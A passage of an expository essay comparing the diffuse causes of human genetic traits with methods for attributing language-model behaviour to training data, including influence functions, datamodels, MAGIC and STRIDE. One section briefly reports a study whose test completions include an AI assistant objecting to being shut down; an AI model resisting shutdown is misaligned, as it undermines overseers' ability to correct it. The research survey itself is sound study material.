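Dense regulation can explain why so many genes have some effect on a trait, but not why variants with large effects are so scarce. *Extreme Polygenicity of Complex Traits Is Explained by Negative Selection* (O'Connor, Schoech and colleagues, 2019) attributes the scarcity to evolution. People with a variant that greatly increases the risk of a serious disease tend to have fewer children, so the variant stays rare. Variants with tiny effects escape this pressure and can become common.

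If a variant has frequency p and each copy changes the trait by β standard deviations, it explains a share of 2p(1 − p)β² of the trait's variation. A variant that adds 1 cm to height would explain about 1.2% of the variation if half of all chromosomes carried it, but only 0.002% if one in 2,000 did. Selection keeps influential variants rare, which evens out the contributions of different parts of the genome. O'Connor and colleagues call this flattening.

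O'Connor and colleagues compared variants with a frequency above 5% with variants between 0.5% and 5%, across 15 traits with enough data. Ideally they would have compared common variants with new mutations, on which selection has not yet acted, but GWAS data don't include new mutations. They measured evenness with an effective number of variants, which resembles the effective number of causes but uses each variant's share of the heritability. If four variants each explain a sixth of the heritability and another 96 split the remaining third evenly, the effective number is about 9. Heritability was about four times more evenly spread among the common variants than among the less common ones, and they know of no explanation other than selection.

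Their estimates for common variants cover 33 traits. The effective number is about 10 for red hair, 3,600 for height, 14,000 for schizophrenia and 32,000 for number of children. The highest estimate being for number of children fits the theory, because that trait is almost a direct measure of what selection acts on.

To estimate what the genome would look like without selection, O'Connor and colleagues modelled 20,000 genes, 5% of which had effects ten times as large as the others. The effective number for new mutations was about 30 times smaller than for common variants. Adding a few genes with effects 100 times as large made it about 600 times smaller. The true ratio is unknown because it depends on how many very influential genes there are.

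Selection also answers two objections that the psychiatrist E. Fuller Torrey raised to the idea that schizophrenia is genetic. He argued that studies had found no genes with large effects, and that evolution would have eliminated genes for such a harmful condition. The Astral Codex Ten post *Evolution Explains Polygenic Structure* credits a reader, Michael Roe, with noticing that the second point explains the first. Evolution has eliminated most variants with large effects or kept them very rare, leaving a great many common variants with small effects.

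The urate study fits this account less well. O'Connor and colleagues expect that the most important genes often won't be those with the strongest common hits, but most of the strongest hits for urate are near its transporter genes. Perhaps ordinary differences in urate hardly affect how many children people have, so selection didn't act against the large effects. Neither study tested this. The variants would also have to do little harm through other traits, since Koch and Sunyaev (2021), in *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, report growing evidence that selection acts on a variant partly through the other traits it affects.

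Nothing in language model training removes documents because they are influential. Developers usually delete duplicate and near-duplicate texts before pretraining, which stops a passage from gaining influence through thousands of copies. They also filter out spam and some harmful pages, and often cap how much a single batch can change the weights. These measures prevent some large effects, but a filter scores the text itself rather than its effect on the model, while natural selection depends on what a variant does to the people who carry it.

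Developers act more like natural selection when they trace an unwanted behaviour to its source and remove the source before training the next model, as OpenAI did with the goblin reward. If they did this for many generations of models, they would eliminate the large causes of unwanted behaviour and leave the small ones, so the remaining problems could become harder to trace. To produce wanted behaviour, they do the reverse and write fine-tuning examples in the hope that a few will have a large effect.

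If selection is the main reason why genetic effects are so diffuse, the causes of a network's behaviour should be much more concentrated than those of height. Dividing height's effective number of 3,600 by the modelled factors of 30 and 600 gives 120 and 6. These figures are only illustrative, and even an effective number of 6 could go with a long tail of small causes. Experiments on cells also suggest that selection plays a role. Liu and colleagues note that when researchers disable genes across the genome, the genes that turn out to matter often have much more obviously relevant functions than the genes near GWAS hits. Selection has had no chance to remove these new changes, but disabling a gene is also more drastic than most natural variation, which could explain part of the difference.

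### Traits that are sums of other traits

Liu and colleagues give educational attainment as an extreme case of a trait that depends on many others. How long people stay in school depends on many aspects of their behaviour and health, each of which presumably has its own core genes. A variant's effect on schooling is then a weighted average of its effects on all these aspects.

This averaging makes causes look more numerous and weaker. Suppose ten independent traits contribute equally to an eleventh, and each of the ten has its own 50 variants, each explaining 2% of its variation. The eleventh trait then has 500 causes, each explaining 0.2% of its variation. A researcher who studied the ten traits separately would need about a tenth as many people to detect the same variants.

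This explanation has limits. Urate is a single substance, and most of the genetic variation in its level seems to act through one organ, the kidney, yet an estimated 12,000 variants affect that level. Defining a trait more narrowly can still reveal causes that a broader definition hides. Testosterone levels in men and women have almost no genetic causes in common, so Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues analysed them as two separate traits.

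Many measures of language models are sums in the same way. A benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions, and a refusal rate for harmful requests covers weapons, fraud and much else. Different documents may matter for each part. It is easier for researchers to choose a narrower measure, such as how often a model uses one word, than for geneticists to find a simpler trait than schizophrenia. If the narrower measure resembles urate, it will have a few recognisable large causes but still have thousands of small ones.

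### Counterparts and experiments

Applying genetic methods to networks requires deciding what corresponds to what. The most natural pairings are all imperfect.

| In genetics | In a language model | Where the pairing fails |
|---|---|---|
| Variant | Training document | A variant is usually a choice between two letters at a fixed position. A document can contain thousands of words on any subject, and its effect may depend on when the model reads it. |
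| Correlated variants | Near-duplicate documents | A variant can correlate with a causal neighbour and have no effect. Near-duplicates can each have the same effect. |
| Environment | Seed | Researchers can study how diet or illness affects height. A seed is an arbitrary number, and a higher one does not push behaviour in any consistent direction. |

The difference between correlated variants and near-duplicate documents matters most for attribution, because correlation makes variants with no effect look like causes, while duplication hides the effects of documents that do have one. Geneticists can also usually add up the effects of separate variants, but this doesn't work for duplicates. Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues found no sign of interactions among the 77 strongest hits for IGF-1, even though many of them are in the same pathway.

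Researchers who study networks can run experiments that geneticists cannot. They can retrain a model without a given document, or change one weight in an exact copy and compare it with the original on the same questions. They can also read every weight and record every intermediate number in a calculation. No one can raise a person again with one letter of DNA changed. Identical twins are the nearest thing to a repeated run, but because they have the same DNA, comparing them cannot show what a different letter would have done.

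These advantages don't make weak causes easy to measure. Separating a document's consistent effect from random variation between training runs still takes many runs with different seeds. The height study could draw on millions of existing people, but researchers have to pay for every model they train. They can afford thousands of runs only with small models, where causes may be more or less concentrated than in large ones.

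Reading every weight in a network also has limits, as reading whole genomes has had in genetics. Even dividing genes into core and peripheral doesn't reliably identify where to intervene. PCSK9 is peripheral under Liu and colleagues' definition because it acts by breaking down a protein that another gene makes, yet it is an important target for drugs that lower cholesterol.

### A pattern for other sciences?

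In *The Omnigenic Model As Metaphor For Life* (2018), Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, suggested that other slow-moving fields might, like genetics, have too many small causes for anyone to find "the" cause. For depression, researchers could build a "polycausal score", modelled on the polygenic score, by measuring a hundred things about each of millions of people, such as the zinc in their blood and whether their mothers loved them as children.

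Alexander doubted that this would work in practice. A genome is a finite list of discrete units, and a person's depression doesn't alter the DNA they inherited, but the psychological causes of depression affect one another. A language model's corpus is more like the genome in these respects. It is finite, developers can keep a complete record of it, and training doesn't change the documents. The exception is text that one model writes and a later model learns from, which could pass on habits such as the goblins.

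The post also contains a counterexample. Multiple sclerosis might explain less than 1% of the variation in depression across a population, but in a few depressed people it is almost the entire cause. The pseudonymous writer tailcalled (2024) built a reply on this point, using programming as a model, in a LessWrong series that begins with *Some epistemological conundrums*. If a careless piece of code takes a thousandth of a second when it should take a millionth, nobody will notice if it runs once. But if it runs for every pair of 10,000 records, it runs 100 million times and takes more than a day. Because such factors multiply, a few pieces of code usually account for most of a program's running time, and programmers learn to find those pieces first. On this view, most problems in life are similar, and population statistics obscure the rare, large causes that matter in an individual case.

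The two views can be reconciled. If there were 400 possible causes, each occurring in one case in 10,000 and shifting the outcome by five standard deviations, each would explain about 0.25% of the variation, and together they would explain all of it. A study of the whole population would find hundreds of causes with tiny shares. But about 96% of cases would have none of these causes, and nearly all the others would have exactly one. Any particular case would therefore have a short explanation, even though the full list of causes would be long. Similarly, a search for everything that could make language models mention goblins might never end, even if one reward explains most of the mentions in one model.

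But cases that attract attention may not be typical. OpenAI investigated the goblins because they were conspicuous, and conspicuous behaviour is more likely to have a large cause. tailcalled considers the same objection about medical patients, and answers that ordinary objects follow the pattern too. A description of a table can mention the book, cup and plant on it and leave out the dust, microbes and wood grain. That example shows that people can often ignore small causes, but it doesn't show how often unnoticed behaviour has a large cause.

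## How the effect of a training example is measured

The most direct way to measure a training example's effect is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. This is called leave-one-out retraining, and repeating it for a whole corpus takes far too much compute. The corpus in *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) has about 11.4 million examples, so leaving out each one in turn would take about 11.4 million training runs.

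Even that would not be enough, because outputs also vary from seed to seed. Suppose that removing an example changes some output by 0.001, while changing the seed typically moves it by 0.1. To get an estimate two standard errors from zero, a researcher would need about 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Using the same seed for both models removes this variation, but the result then applies only to that seed.

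### Retraining on random subsets

A datamodel, which Ilyas, Park and colleagues introduced in 2022, gets information about every example from every run. The researcher trains many models, each on a random subset of the data, and records the same output from each. Write wᵢ = 1 if example i was in the subset and wᵢ = 0 if it was not. The researcher then fits the equation

predicted output = b + τ₁w₁ + τ₂w₂ + … + τₙwₙ

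where b is a constant and τᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. The equation has the same form as a polygenic score, but random subsets leave no correlated neighbours to contend with.

A datamodel can detect causes that leave-one-out retraining misses. If two documents state the same fact, removing one has no effect while the other remains. But if each document has an even chance of being in a random training subset, adding the first makes a difference whenever the second is absent, which is half the time, so each document gets an effect of 0.5.

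Suppose instead that the model needs both documents to learn the fact. Adding either one makes a difference only when the other is already present, so each document again gets 0.5. Yet deleting one document from the full corpus has no effect in the first case, while in the second the model no longer learns the fact. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes more generally that a list of individual scores does not retain all joint effects, so different patterns of interaction can produce the same list.

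Datamodels still take a lot of compute to estimate. If there are fewer training runs than examples, infinitely many sets of effects fit the results equally well, so the researcher needs another assumption to choose among them.

### Influence functions

Influence functions avoid retraining altogether. They estimate what would happen if an example counted slightly less in training, and extend that estimate in a straight line to the point where it doesn't count at all. Statisticians developed the method in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. For an output f and a training example z, the formula is

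change in f when z is removed ≈ ∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The last factor, ∇L(z), is the gradient of the loss on example z. It gives the rate at which that loss changes as each weight increases. If training has reached a minimum of the total loss, the gradients of all the examples sum to zero, and removing z lets the weights move in a direction that increases the loss on z.

How far the weights move depends on H, the Hessian or curvature matrix, which describes how steeply the total loss rises as the weights leave their trained values. A small pull moves the weights a long way in directions where the loss is nearly flat, but the other examples hold them in place where it rises steeply. Multiplying the pull by the inverse, H⁻¹, gives the movement of the weights. Multiplying that movement by the first factor, ∇f, which is the gradient of the output, gives the change in the output.

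A simple example of the formula uses a model that predicts y as θx, where θ is its only weight. The training examples (x, y) are (1, 2), (2, 3) and (3, 2), and the loss on each is half the squared error. The best weight is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², so θ = 14/14 = 1. The curvature of the total loss is the sum of x², or 14.

For the example (3, 2), the model predicts 3, which is 1 too high. The gradient of the loss is the error times x, or 1 × 3 = 3. According to the formula, removing this example raises θ by 3/14, or about 0.21. If the output f is the prediction at x = 2, then ∇f is 2 and the estimated change in f is 2 × 3/14, or about 0.43. The table compares the estimated changes in θ with those from refitting the model.

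| Removed | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | −0.071 | −0.077 |
| (2, 3) | −0.143 | −0.200 |
| (3, 2) | +0.214 | +0.600 |
| (1, 2) and (2, 3) | −0.214 | −0.333 |

The estimate for (3, 2) is poor because that example supplies 9 of the 14 units of curvature. Removing it leaves 5, so the actual change is 3/5. In a corpus of millions, one example normally supplies a tiny share of the curvature and the error is small, but the error grows when researchers remove large groups. The last row also shows that effects need not be additive even in linear regression, since the actual changes from removing the two examples separately sum to −0.277, which differs from the change when both are removed together.

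For a language model, the curvature matrix H is too big to store. OpenAI's GPT-2 small (2019) has 124 million weights, so its H has about 15 million billion entries. K-FAC approximates H by ignoring the interactions between layers and building each layer's curvature from two small matrices. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the error signals at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, this replaces a trillion entries with two million. EK-FAC keeps the directions defined by the two matrices but re-estimates the curvature along each direction from the training data. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC on models with up to 52 billion weights.

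### Scoring the predictions

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Researchers draw random subsets of the training data, retrain a model on each, and record the output of interest. For each subset, they add up the method's scores for the examples in it, which gives a predicted output. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, usually averaged over many test questions. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance. Because the LDS uses only ranks, a method can score well even if all its estimates are a hundred times too large.

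Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (*Bergson*, 2026) compared four methods on GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text. They retrained the model 400 times and averaged the scores over 50 test passages.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step of the training run | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run, with curvature and gradients treated as constant within each | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
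| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

These scores depend on the test as well as the method. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) reports a similar experiment in which EK-FAC got an LDS of 0.464. The experiment averaged EK-FAC's estimates over ten models and the actual outputs over five retrainings per subset.

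### Differentiating through the training run

*MAGIC* makes a straight-line estimate too, but it doesn't assume that training ended at a minimum. It works backwards through the run from the final output. At each step, it calculates how the output would have changed if an example in that step's batch had counted slightly more. The sum of these changes is the example's exact influence for that run, apart from rounding.

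In the largest test, the researchers fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, on roughly 300,000 examples of instructions and answers. They removed a random 1% of the examples, retrained, and measured the loss on multiple-choice exam questions. The LDS was 0.97, while EK-FAC and another established method did no better than guessing. This suggests that the effects of fine-tuning examples are close to additive for small random deletions. The score fell as they removed more data, up to 20%, because the true relationship departs from the linear prediction.

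This precision depends on holding the seed fixed. *MAGIC* splits the expected squared error of any prediction f̂ into two parts:

E[(f̂ − f)²] = (f̂ − E[f])² + E[(f − E[f])²]

Here f is the output of a model trained on a given dataset, and E[f] is its average over seeds. The first part is the squared distance between the prediction and that average, which a better method can reduce. The second is the variance between training runs, which no method can predict from the data. If the average output is 2.0, the standard deviation between seeds is 0.3, and the prediction is 2.1, the expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. A perfect method would still have an error of 0.09. If the seed is fixed, f always equals E[f], so the second part is zero.

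Explaining each output takes as much computation as three to five training runs. That is practical for one output of a small model, but not for hundreds of outputs of a large one. The method also needs training to be smooth, so that doubling a small change in an example's weight roughly doubles its effect. Many standard training procedures are not smooth, but researchers can often modify them so that they are. One simple fix is to run a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, although this ignores whatever those steps contributed.

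MAGIC can also help choose interventions. Quirke and colleagues used it on a model with seven billion weights, fine-tuned on 130 million word fragments that included material related to biological weapons. They removed the 10% of fragments that MAGIC rated most helpful for questions on that subject and retrained the model. Its loss on the questions rose by 0.062, compared with 0.003 after they removed a random 10%. They removed 13 million fragments each time, so the result doesn't show that removing a small number would have been enough.

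### How retraining noise lowers the score

Researchers who don't fix the seed compare predictions with noisy outcomes, which lowers the correlation even if the predictions are perfect. Let λ be the variance of an output between seeds divided by its variance between subsets. If ρ is the correlation with the average output over all seeds, and researchers average R retrainings per subset, then the correlation they can expect to observe is

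ρ / √(1 + λ/R)

Vary and colleagues derive this for the ordinary correlation, and a similar reduction applies to the rank correlation in the LDS. They estimated λ by training several models on each subset, since differences between models trained on the same subset can come only from the seed. The typical λ was 3.43 for an image classifier trained from scratch, 0.39 for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, and 0.19 for another fine-tuned language model.

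With λ = 3.43 and one retraining per subset, even a perfect method would get a correlation of only 0.48 (1/√4.43). With λ = 0.39, it would get 0.85. Averaging over more seeds helps but takes a lot of compute, so Vary and colleagues subtract the estimated noise, which requires as few as two retrainings per subset.

### Attribution for pretraining

STRIDE aims to attribute behaviour to pretraining data without the computation needed to get gradients for every example. It draws random subsets of the corpus and trains a small add-on for each, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. Each add-on improves the model's predictions on its subset while keeping them nearly the same elsewhere, which is meant to imitate the effect of training on that subset. For a new question, STRIDE measures how much each add-on changes the model's loss, then works out which influences of individual examples would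 add up to those changes.

Dagli and colleagues tested STRIDE on four models with between 286 million and 1.38 billion weights. To find the true effects, they used 256 subsets for each model size, with about 30% of the data in each subset, and averaged the results over 500 questions. STRIDE's LDS was between 0.158 and 0.179. The best alternative, a learned measure of text similarity called AirRep, scored between 0.141 and 0.159 on the three smaller models and was too slow for the largest. A simple search for shared words scored between 0.084 and 0.095.

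An LDS of 0.17, when squared, corresponds to about 3% of the variation. The 0.17 is an average, and the correlation varied a good deal from question to question. It probably also understates what the data could predict. If each outcome came from one training run and the noise were as large as in the image classifier, the correlation without noise would be about 0.36, or 13% of the variation. At the noise level of the fine-tuned GPT-2, it would be 0.20, or 4%.

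Noise is only one reason for the low score. Removing 70% of the corpus is a much bigger change than the deletions for which MAGIC's estimates were accurate, so the effects may be far from additive. STRIDE's individual estimates may also be wrong. Geneticists looking for missing heritability had an independent estimate of total heritability. Researchers could get a comparable estimate for pretraining by measuring the noise as Vary and colleagues did.

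### Why STRIDE's short lists don't prove sparseness

In its largest setting, STRIDE estimates 11.4 million influences from 1,000 measurements. It chooses among the many possible solutions by assuming that most influences are zero. In practice, it looks for influences that fit the measurements while keeping the sum of their absolute values small.

STRIDE selects the explanation with the smallest total influence, so it can produce a short list of examples even when the effect is spread across many. Suppose one subset contains examples A and C, another contains B and C, and each subset changes the output by 1. A and B could each have an influence of 1, or C alone could. The measurements fit both explanations, but STRIDE selects C because its total influence is 1 rather than 2.

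By a theorem about such problems, the number of measurements needed to recover k non-zero influences among n examples is roughly proportional to k × ln(n/k). Dagli and colleagues illustrate this with k = 50, for which the formula gives 617, suggesting that 1,000 measurements are enough. For 5,000 influential examples it gives about 39,000, so STRIDE could not reliably have identified that many even if they were all truly influential.

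For pretraining, STRIDE typically returned 53 to 56 examples per question. For four fine-tuning datasets, it typically gave non-zero influence to about a third of the examples, or between 17,000 and 81,000. The difference could reflect how the two kinds of training work, but STRIDE's settings also affect how many examples it returns.

Appendix B.6 of the *STRIDE* paper reports separate tests on small models that classify images or medical records. When Dagli and colleagues removed the top-ranked examples and retrained, the model's confidence in its original answer generally fell much more than after random removals. In a second test on retrained models, STRIDE had the highest LDS on two datasets, but other methods matched or beat it on the rest. A plot shows influence concentrated on a small fraction of examples, but it uses STRIDE's own scores, so it is not a test of the assumption behind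 them. The removal tests are independent evidence that the top examples matter. They don't measure the combined influence of the remaining examples, and none of the models is a language model.

Dagli and colleagues also ran a smaller check on the language models themselves, comparing one training step on the 10, 20 or 50 top-ranked examples with one step on random examples. The log-probability of the test text differed by at most 0.0125 per word fragment, and the sign of the difference varied. A single small step may be too weak a test to reveal much, but the result gives little support to the short lists.

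### The dispute over fragility

*Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) tested influence estimates on image classifiers of many sizes. The estimates were fairly accurate in small, shallow networks but often wrong in deep and wide ones. Their accuracy also depended on the training settings, the method used to approximate the curvature, and the choice of test image.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) traced the mismatch between influence function estimates and the results of retraining to five sources. Two are calculation errors, which come from the linear approximation and from approximating the inverse of the curvature matrix. The other three were much larger, and arise because the influence function formula describes a different experiment from retraining.

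Retraining starts from random weights, whereas the formula starts from the trained ones. Researchers also add a small constant to the curvature so that its inverse exists, which also keeps the weights near their current values. And training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so more training would change the model even if no example were removed.

Bae and colleagues therefore define a quantity that influence functions do estimate well, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It measures the effect of adjusting the finished model's weights to increase the loss on one example, with penalties for changing the predictions on the training data and for moving the weights. For each of five image classifiers, they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time. The correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining from scratch ranged from −0.55 to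 0.45, while the correlation between the influence estimates and the PBRF ranged from 0.81 to 0.99.

This answer justifies using influence functions for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It does not help much with explaining how a model came to generalize as it does, because that requires knowing what training on different data would have produced, while the PBRF describes how to make a finished model partly forget an example. Researchers still use both the PBRF and retraining as standards. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF, while the LDS uses retraining, so a method can look accurate by one standard and poor by the other.

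Two later results support using influence functions to estimate the effects of retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues showed that, under certain assumptions, the formula approximates differentiating through a long training run, even when the loss has many minima. They interpret it as an estimate of how the distribution of trained models shifts when the data changes. MAGIC's success suggests that a linear estimate is adequate for small changes to smooth fine-tuning runs, and that most of the error comes from the shortcuts used to calculate it. The criticism still applies to ordinary influence estimates on language models. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several recent studies in which these estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing or reweighting data.

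### Tests with known causes

Researchers can also test an attribution method on behaviour whose source they already know. Dagli and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on web text to which they had added 100 copies each of certain maths problems. The model then solved 82–90% of those problems and about 10% of similar problems it had not seen. STRIDE gave a copy of the relevant problem one of its most extreme scores in 33% of cases, and the gradient-based method LoGRA did so in 62%. AirRep found a copy in 92% of cases, but it did so just as often when the model had failed to learn the answer, so it was detecting matching text rather than an effect on the model. The duplication may have made the test harder by hiding the effect of each copy.

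Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a controlled test of influence functions on pretraining data. They trained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion word fragments, and trained matching models after removing every sentence they could find with a particular grammatical construction or fact. For the test questions that only the model with the full data got right, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. To isolate the construction or fact, they ranked sentences by how much more each one influenced the correct version of a test sentence than an incorrect version.

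For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked training sentences contained the same construction. The best figure was 51% for two other constructions and 30% for reflexives such as "himself", for which a plain word search reached 100%. Many of the highest-ranked sentences that lacked the construction contained related grammar, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for "the boy hurt himself", and may have helped the model learn the rule.

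Facts were harder to trace. At most 35% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, such as Paris and France. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of them mentioned only one part. The estimates could be wrong, but models may also learn facts partly from indirect evidence. Of about 113 facts that one model had learned, 52 disappeared when Sindlinger and colleagues removed the supporting sentences, and 61 survived. Some may have survived because the filters missed relevant sentences. With only one seed per model, some of the changes may also be due to chance.

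*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that word search does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others. Its own experiments change one property of the corpus at a time and show that attribution becomes less accurate when the corpus repeats information.

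## How concentrated the influence of training data is

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* gave the first estimates of how unevenly pretraining data influences the outputs of large language models. The researchers studied four models with between 810 million and 52 billion weights. They collected completions (texts that continue a prompt), including statements of fact, solutions to maths problems, computer code, and conversations in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For each completion, they estimated the influence of millions of training sequences, each 512 tokens (word fragments) long. The estimates describe adjustments to a finished model, so they are only a rough guide to the effects of retraining it on different data.

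An influence of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence to the training data would raise the completion's log-probability by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. Influences above 0.1 were rare. The study plots the largest influences for eight completions, and none exceeds 1. Raising a completion's probability from one in a million to one in two takes an increase of about 13 in log-probability, which would require about 130 sequences with an influence of 0.1 each if their effects were additive. The researchers concluded that the completions they examined came from many sequences together.

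In one completion, an assistant rejects a proposal to trade some harmlessness for helpfulness. For the smallest model, the most influential training sequence had an influence of 0.681 and shared the phrase "race to the bottom" with the completion. For the largest model, the most influential sequence had an influence of 0.126 and discussed how to design an AI agent's objectives. The researchers saw a similar shift from shared words to shared themes in other completions, but these two influences alone are not enough to conclude that single sequences matter less in larger models.

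### Unequal shares

Although no sequence had a large influence, some had far more than others. The researchers examined the 500 most influential of over five million sequences and found that, for most completions, a power law best fitted the distribution of influence. This means the share of sequences with an influence above x is proportional to x⁻ᵃ. If a is 2, a quarter as many sequences have an influence above 2x as above x. A smaller a means very influential sequences are more common.

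The published exponents are ambiguous. The paper reports 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57 for three completions and describes the standard deviations of the fitted power laws as infinite. Under the paper's formula, these exponents are values of a, but the standard deviation is infinite only if a is 2 or less. The description is correct if the reported numbers are instead exponents of the probability density, which are one larger than a, so that 2.1 means an a of 1.1. Scanning ten times as many sequences would typically make the largest influence found about three times as large if a is 2.1, but eight times as large if a is 1.1.

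The study also measured concentration without using the exponents. In the model with 22 billion weights, the top 1% of the scanned sequences accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the completion.

The researchers call this a very crude measure and suspect that it understates the concentration, because it leaves out negative influence. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 sequences each have an influence of 1, while half of the rest have 0.05 and half have −0.05. The top 1% then has only 29% of the positive influence, but it accounts for the whole net effect because the small influences cancel out. The researchers knew of no good way to correct for this.

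### From shares to numbers

A small share of the training data can account for much of the influence on a completion and still contain far too many sequences to list. A corpus of 10 trillion word fragments contains about 19.5 billion sequences of 512 fragments, so the most influential 1% would be about 195 million sequences. Reading one per minute, day and night, would take about 370 years. If the shares from the 22-billion-weight model held for this corpus, those sequences would account for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence on a single completion.

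The effective number of causes supports a similar conclusion. If influence were spread evenly within the top 1% and within the rest, the effective number would be about 720 million if the top 1% had 52% of the influence, and about 8.8 billion if it had 12%. These are upper limits, because unequal influence within either group would lower the number. But even if the true number were a thousand times smaller, it would be in the hundreds of thousands or millions.

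These calculations assume that the shares hold in a much larger corpus, which they might if it had the same mix of text. If most of the additional text were irrelevant to the completion, the number of important sequences would grow more slowly than the corpus. But even the top 1% of a scan of 10 million sequences is 100,000 sequences, too many for a person to check. The scans may also have missed the most influential sequences, since they covered only a fraction of the training data.

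### When one example is enough

Some behaviour does depend on a single training example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, looked for such cases in image classifiers. They were testing Feldman's theory that a classifier has to memorise rare examples to do well, because natural data contains many kinds of things that appear only once or twice. A classifier trained on one photograph of an odd-looking boat can use it to recognise a similar boat, but it can't distinguish in advance between a useful rare example and a labelling mistake.

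Feldman and Zhang measured memorisation by how much including an image in the training data raises a classifier's chance of labelling that image correctly. They trained 2,000 classifiers on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and compared those trained with a given image to those trained without it. They measured each training image's effect on test images in the same way. Because they retrained the models, their results don't depend on the assumptions behind influence functions.

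For 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set, at least one memorised training image on its own raised the chance of a correct label by 15 percentage points or more. For 1,298 of these, only one training image had so large an effect. The training and test images usually looked alike. No such training image was found for the other 97% of the test set.

Memorised images were common, but as a group they contributed only slightly more to accuracy than randomly chosen images. About 32% of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random.

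Language models also memorise some texts much more than others. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) compared the loss on a text between models that had seen it in training and models that had not. Most differences were near zero, but English and Italian had long tails of strongly memorised texts, and French had a few extreme cases. These scores measure a text's effect on predictions of the same text, not generalization. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can help a model handle new combinations of what it has seen.

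### Phrases that occur thousands of times

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, compared the predictions of language models with counts of which words follow each phrase in their training corpus. If a phrase occurs 100 times and "mat" follows it 80 times and "sofa" 20 times, the counts give probabilities of 80% and 20%. A model that memorised the corpus perfectly would predict these probabilities. Izzo measured the mismatch as half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and counted probabilities, so a model that predicted 70% and 30% would have a mismatch of 0.1. The measure ranges from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1.

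The models came from the Pythia family and had 70 million to 12 billion weights. For 20% of the phrases tested, the mismatch was at most 0.0056. Because nearly all long passages occur only once, Izzo sampled phrases of different lengths and frequencies in roughly equal numbers. The models may therefore reproduce the counts for a different share of ordinary text.

Among the tenth of phrases that the largest model matched best, the median phrase occurred about 22,000 times. Many were pieces of computer code or formatting with only one likely continuation. The causes of these predictions are easy to list, since a text search finds every occurrence. But no single occurrence has much effect, because deleting one would change the probabilities calculated from the counts by at most about one part in 22,000.

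Among the tenth of phrases with the worst matches, the median phrase occurred twice, and the model usually assigned low probability to the words that had followed it. One or two occurrences were not enough for the model to memorise the continuation. Some rare phrases had smaller mismatches because similar text elsewhere made the continuation predictable, as in numbered lists and program error reports.

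The counts also failed to explain some predictions for common phrases. Among phrases that occurred at least 10,000 times, the mismatch was larger when many continuations were possible. One piece of code occurred 14,151 times and still had a mismatch of 0.79. All the phrases came from the training data, so the study shows how well the models fitted that data but doesn't directly measure generalization.

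### Recalled facts

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) compared factual recall with mathematical reasoning in two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions involving two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line, or simple equations. For each answer, they ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents by estimated influence, again using EK-FAC.

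They then searched the 500 most influential documents, or the top 0.01%, for the answer and found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one. The larger model's questions were more obscure, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, so the sample may have contained fewer documents with the answers.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) avoided the sampling problem by searching an entire pretraining corpus. Their largest model had 8 billion weights, and its corpus contained 365 million passages. For each of 5,415 facts, they ranked every passage with TrackStar, which compares compressed gradients. For 51.5% of the facts, at least one of the ten highest-ranked passages stated the fact.

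However, the passages that state a fact do not always have the most influence. Chang and colleagues trained the finished model for one more step on a single passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. The passages that TrackStar ranked highest raised that probability about 2.5 times as much as those found by a word search, although the word search was better at finding passages that stated the fact. Many of TrackStar's passages mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, or supported a guess. The model correctly named Addis Ababa as the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, but the top passage was about a different man named Alemayehu.

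This test measures only what the finished model can still learn. If the model learned a fact early in training, another statement of it may have little effect, even if earlier statements caused the model to learn it. Chang and colleagues suggest this is one reason passages stating the most common facts ranked lower.

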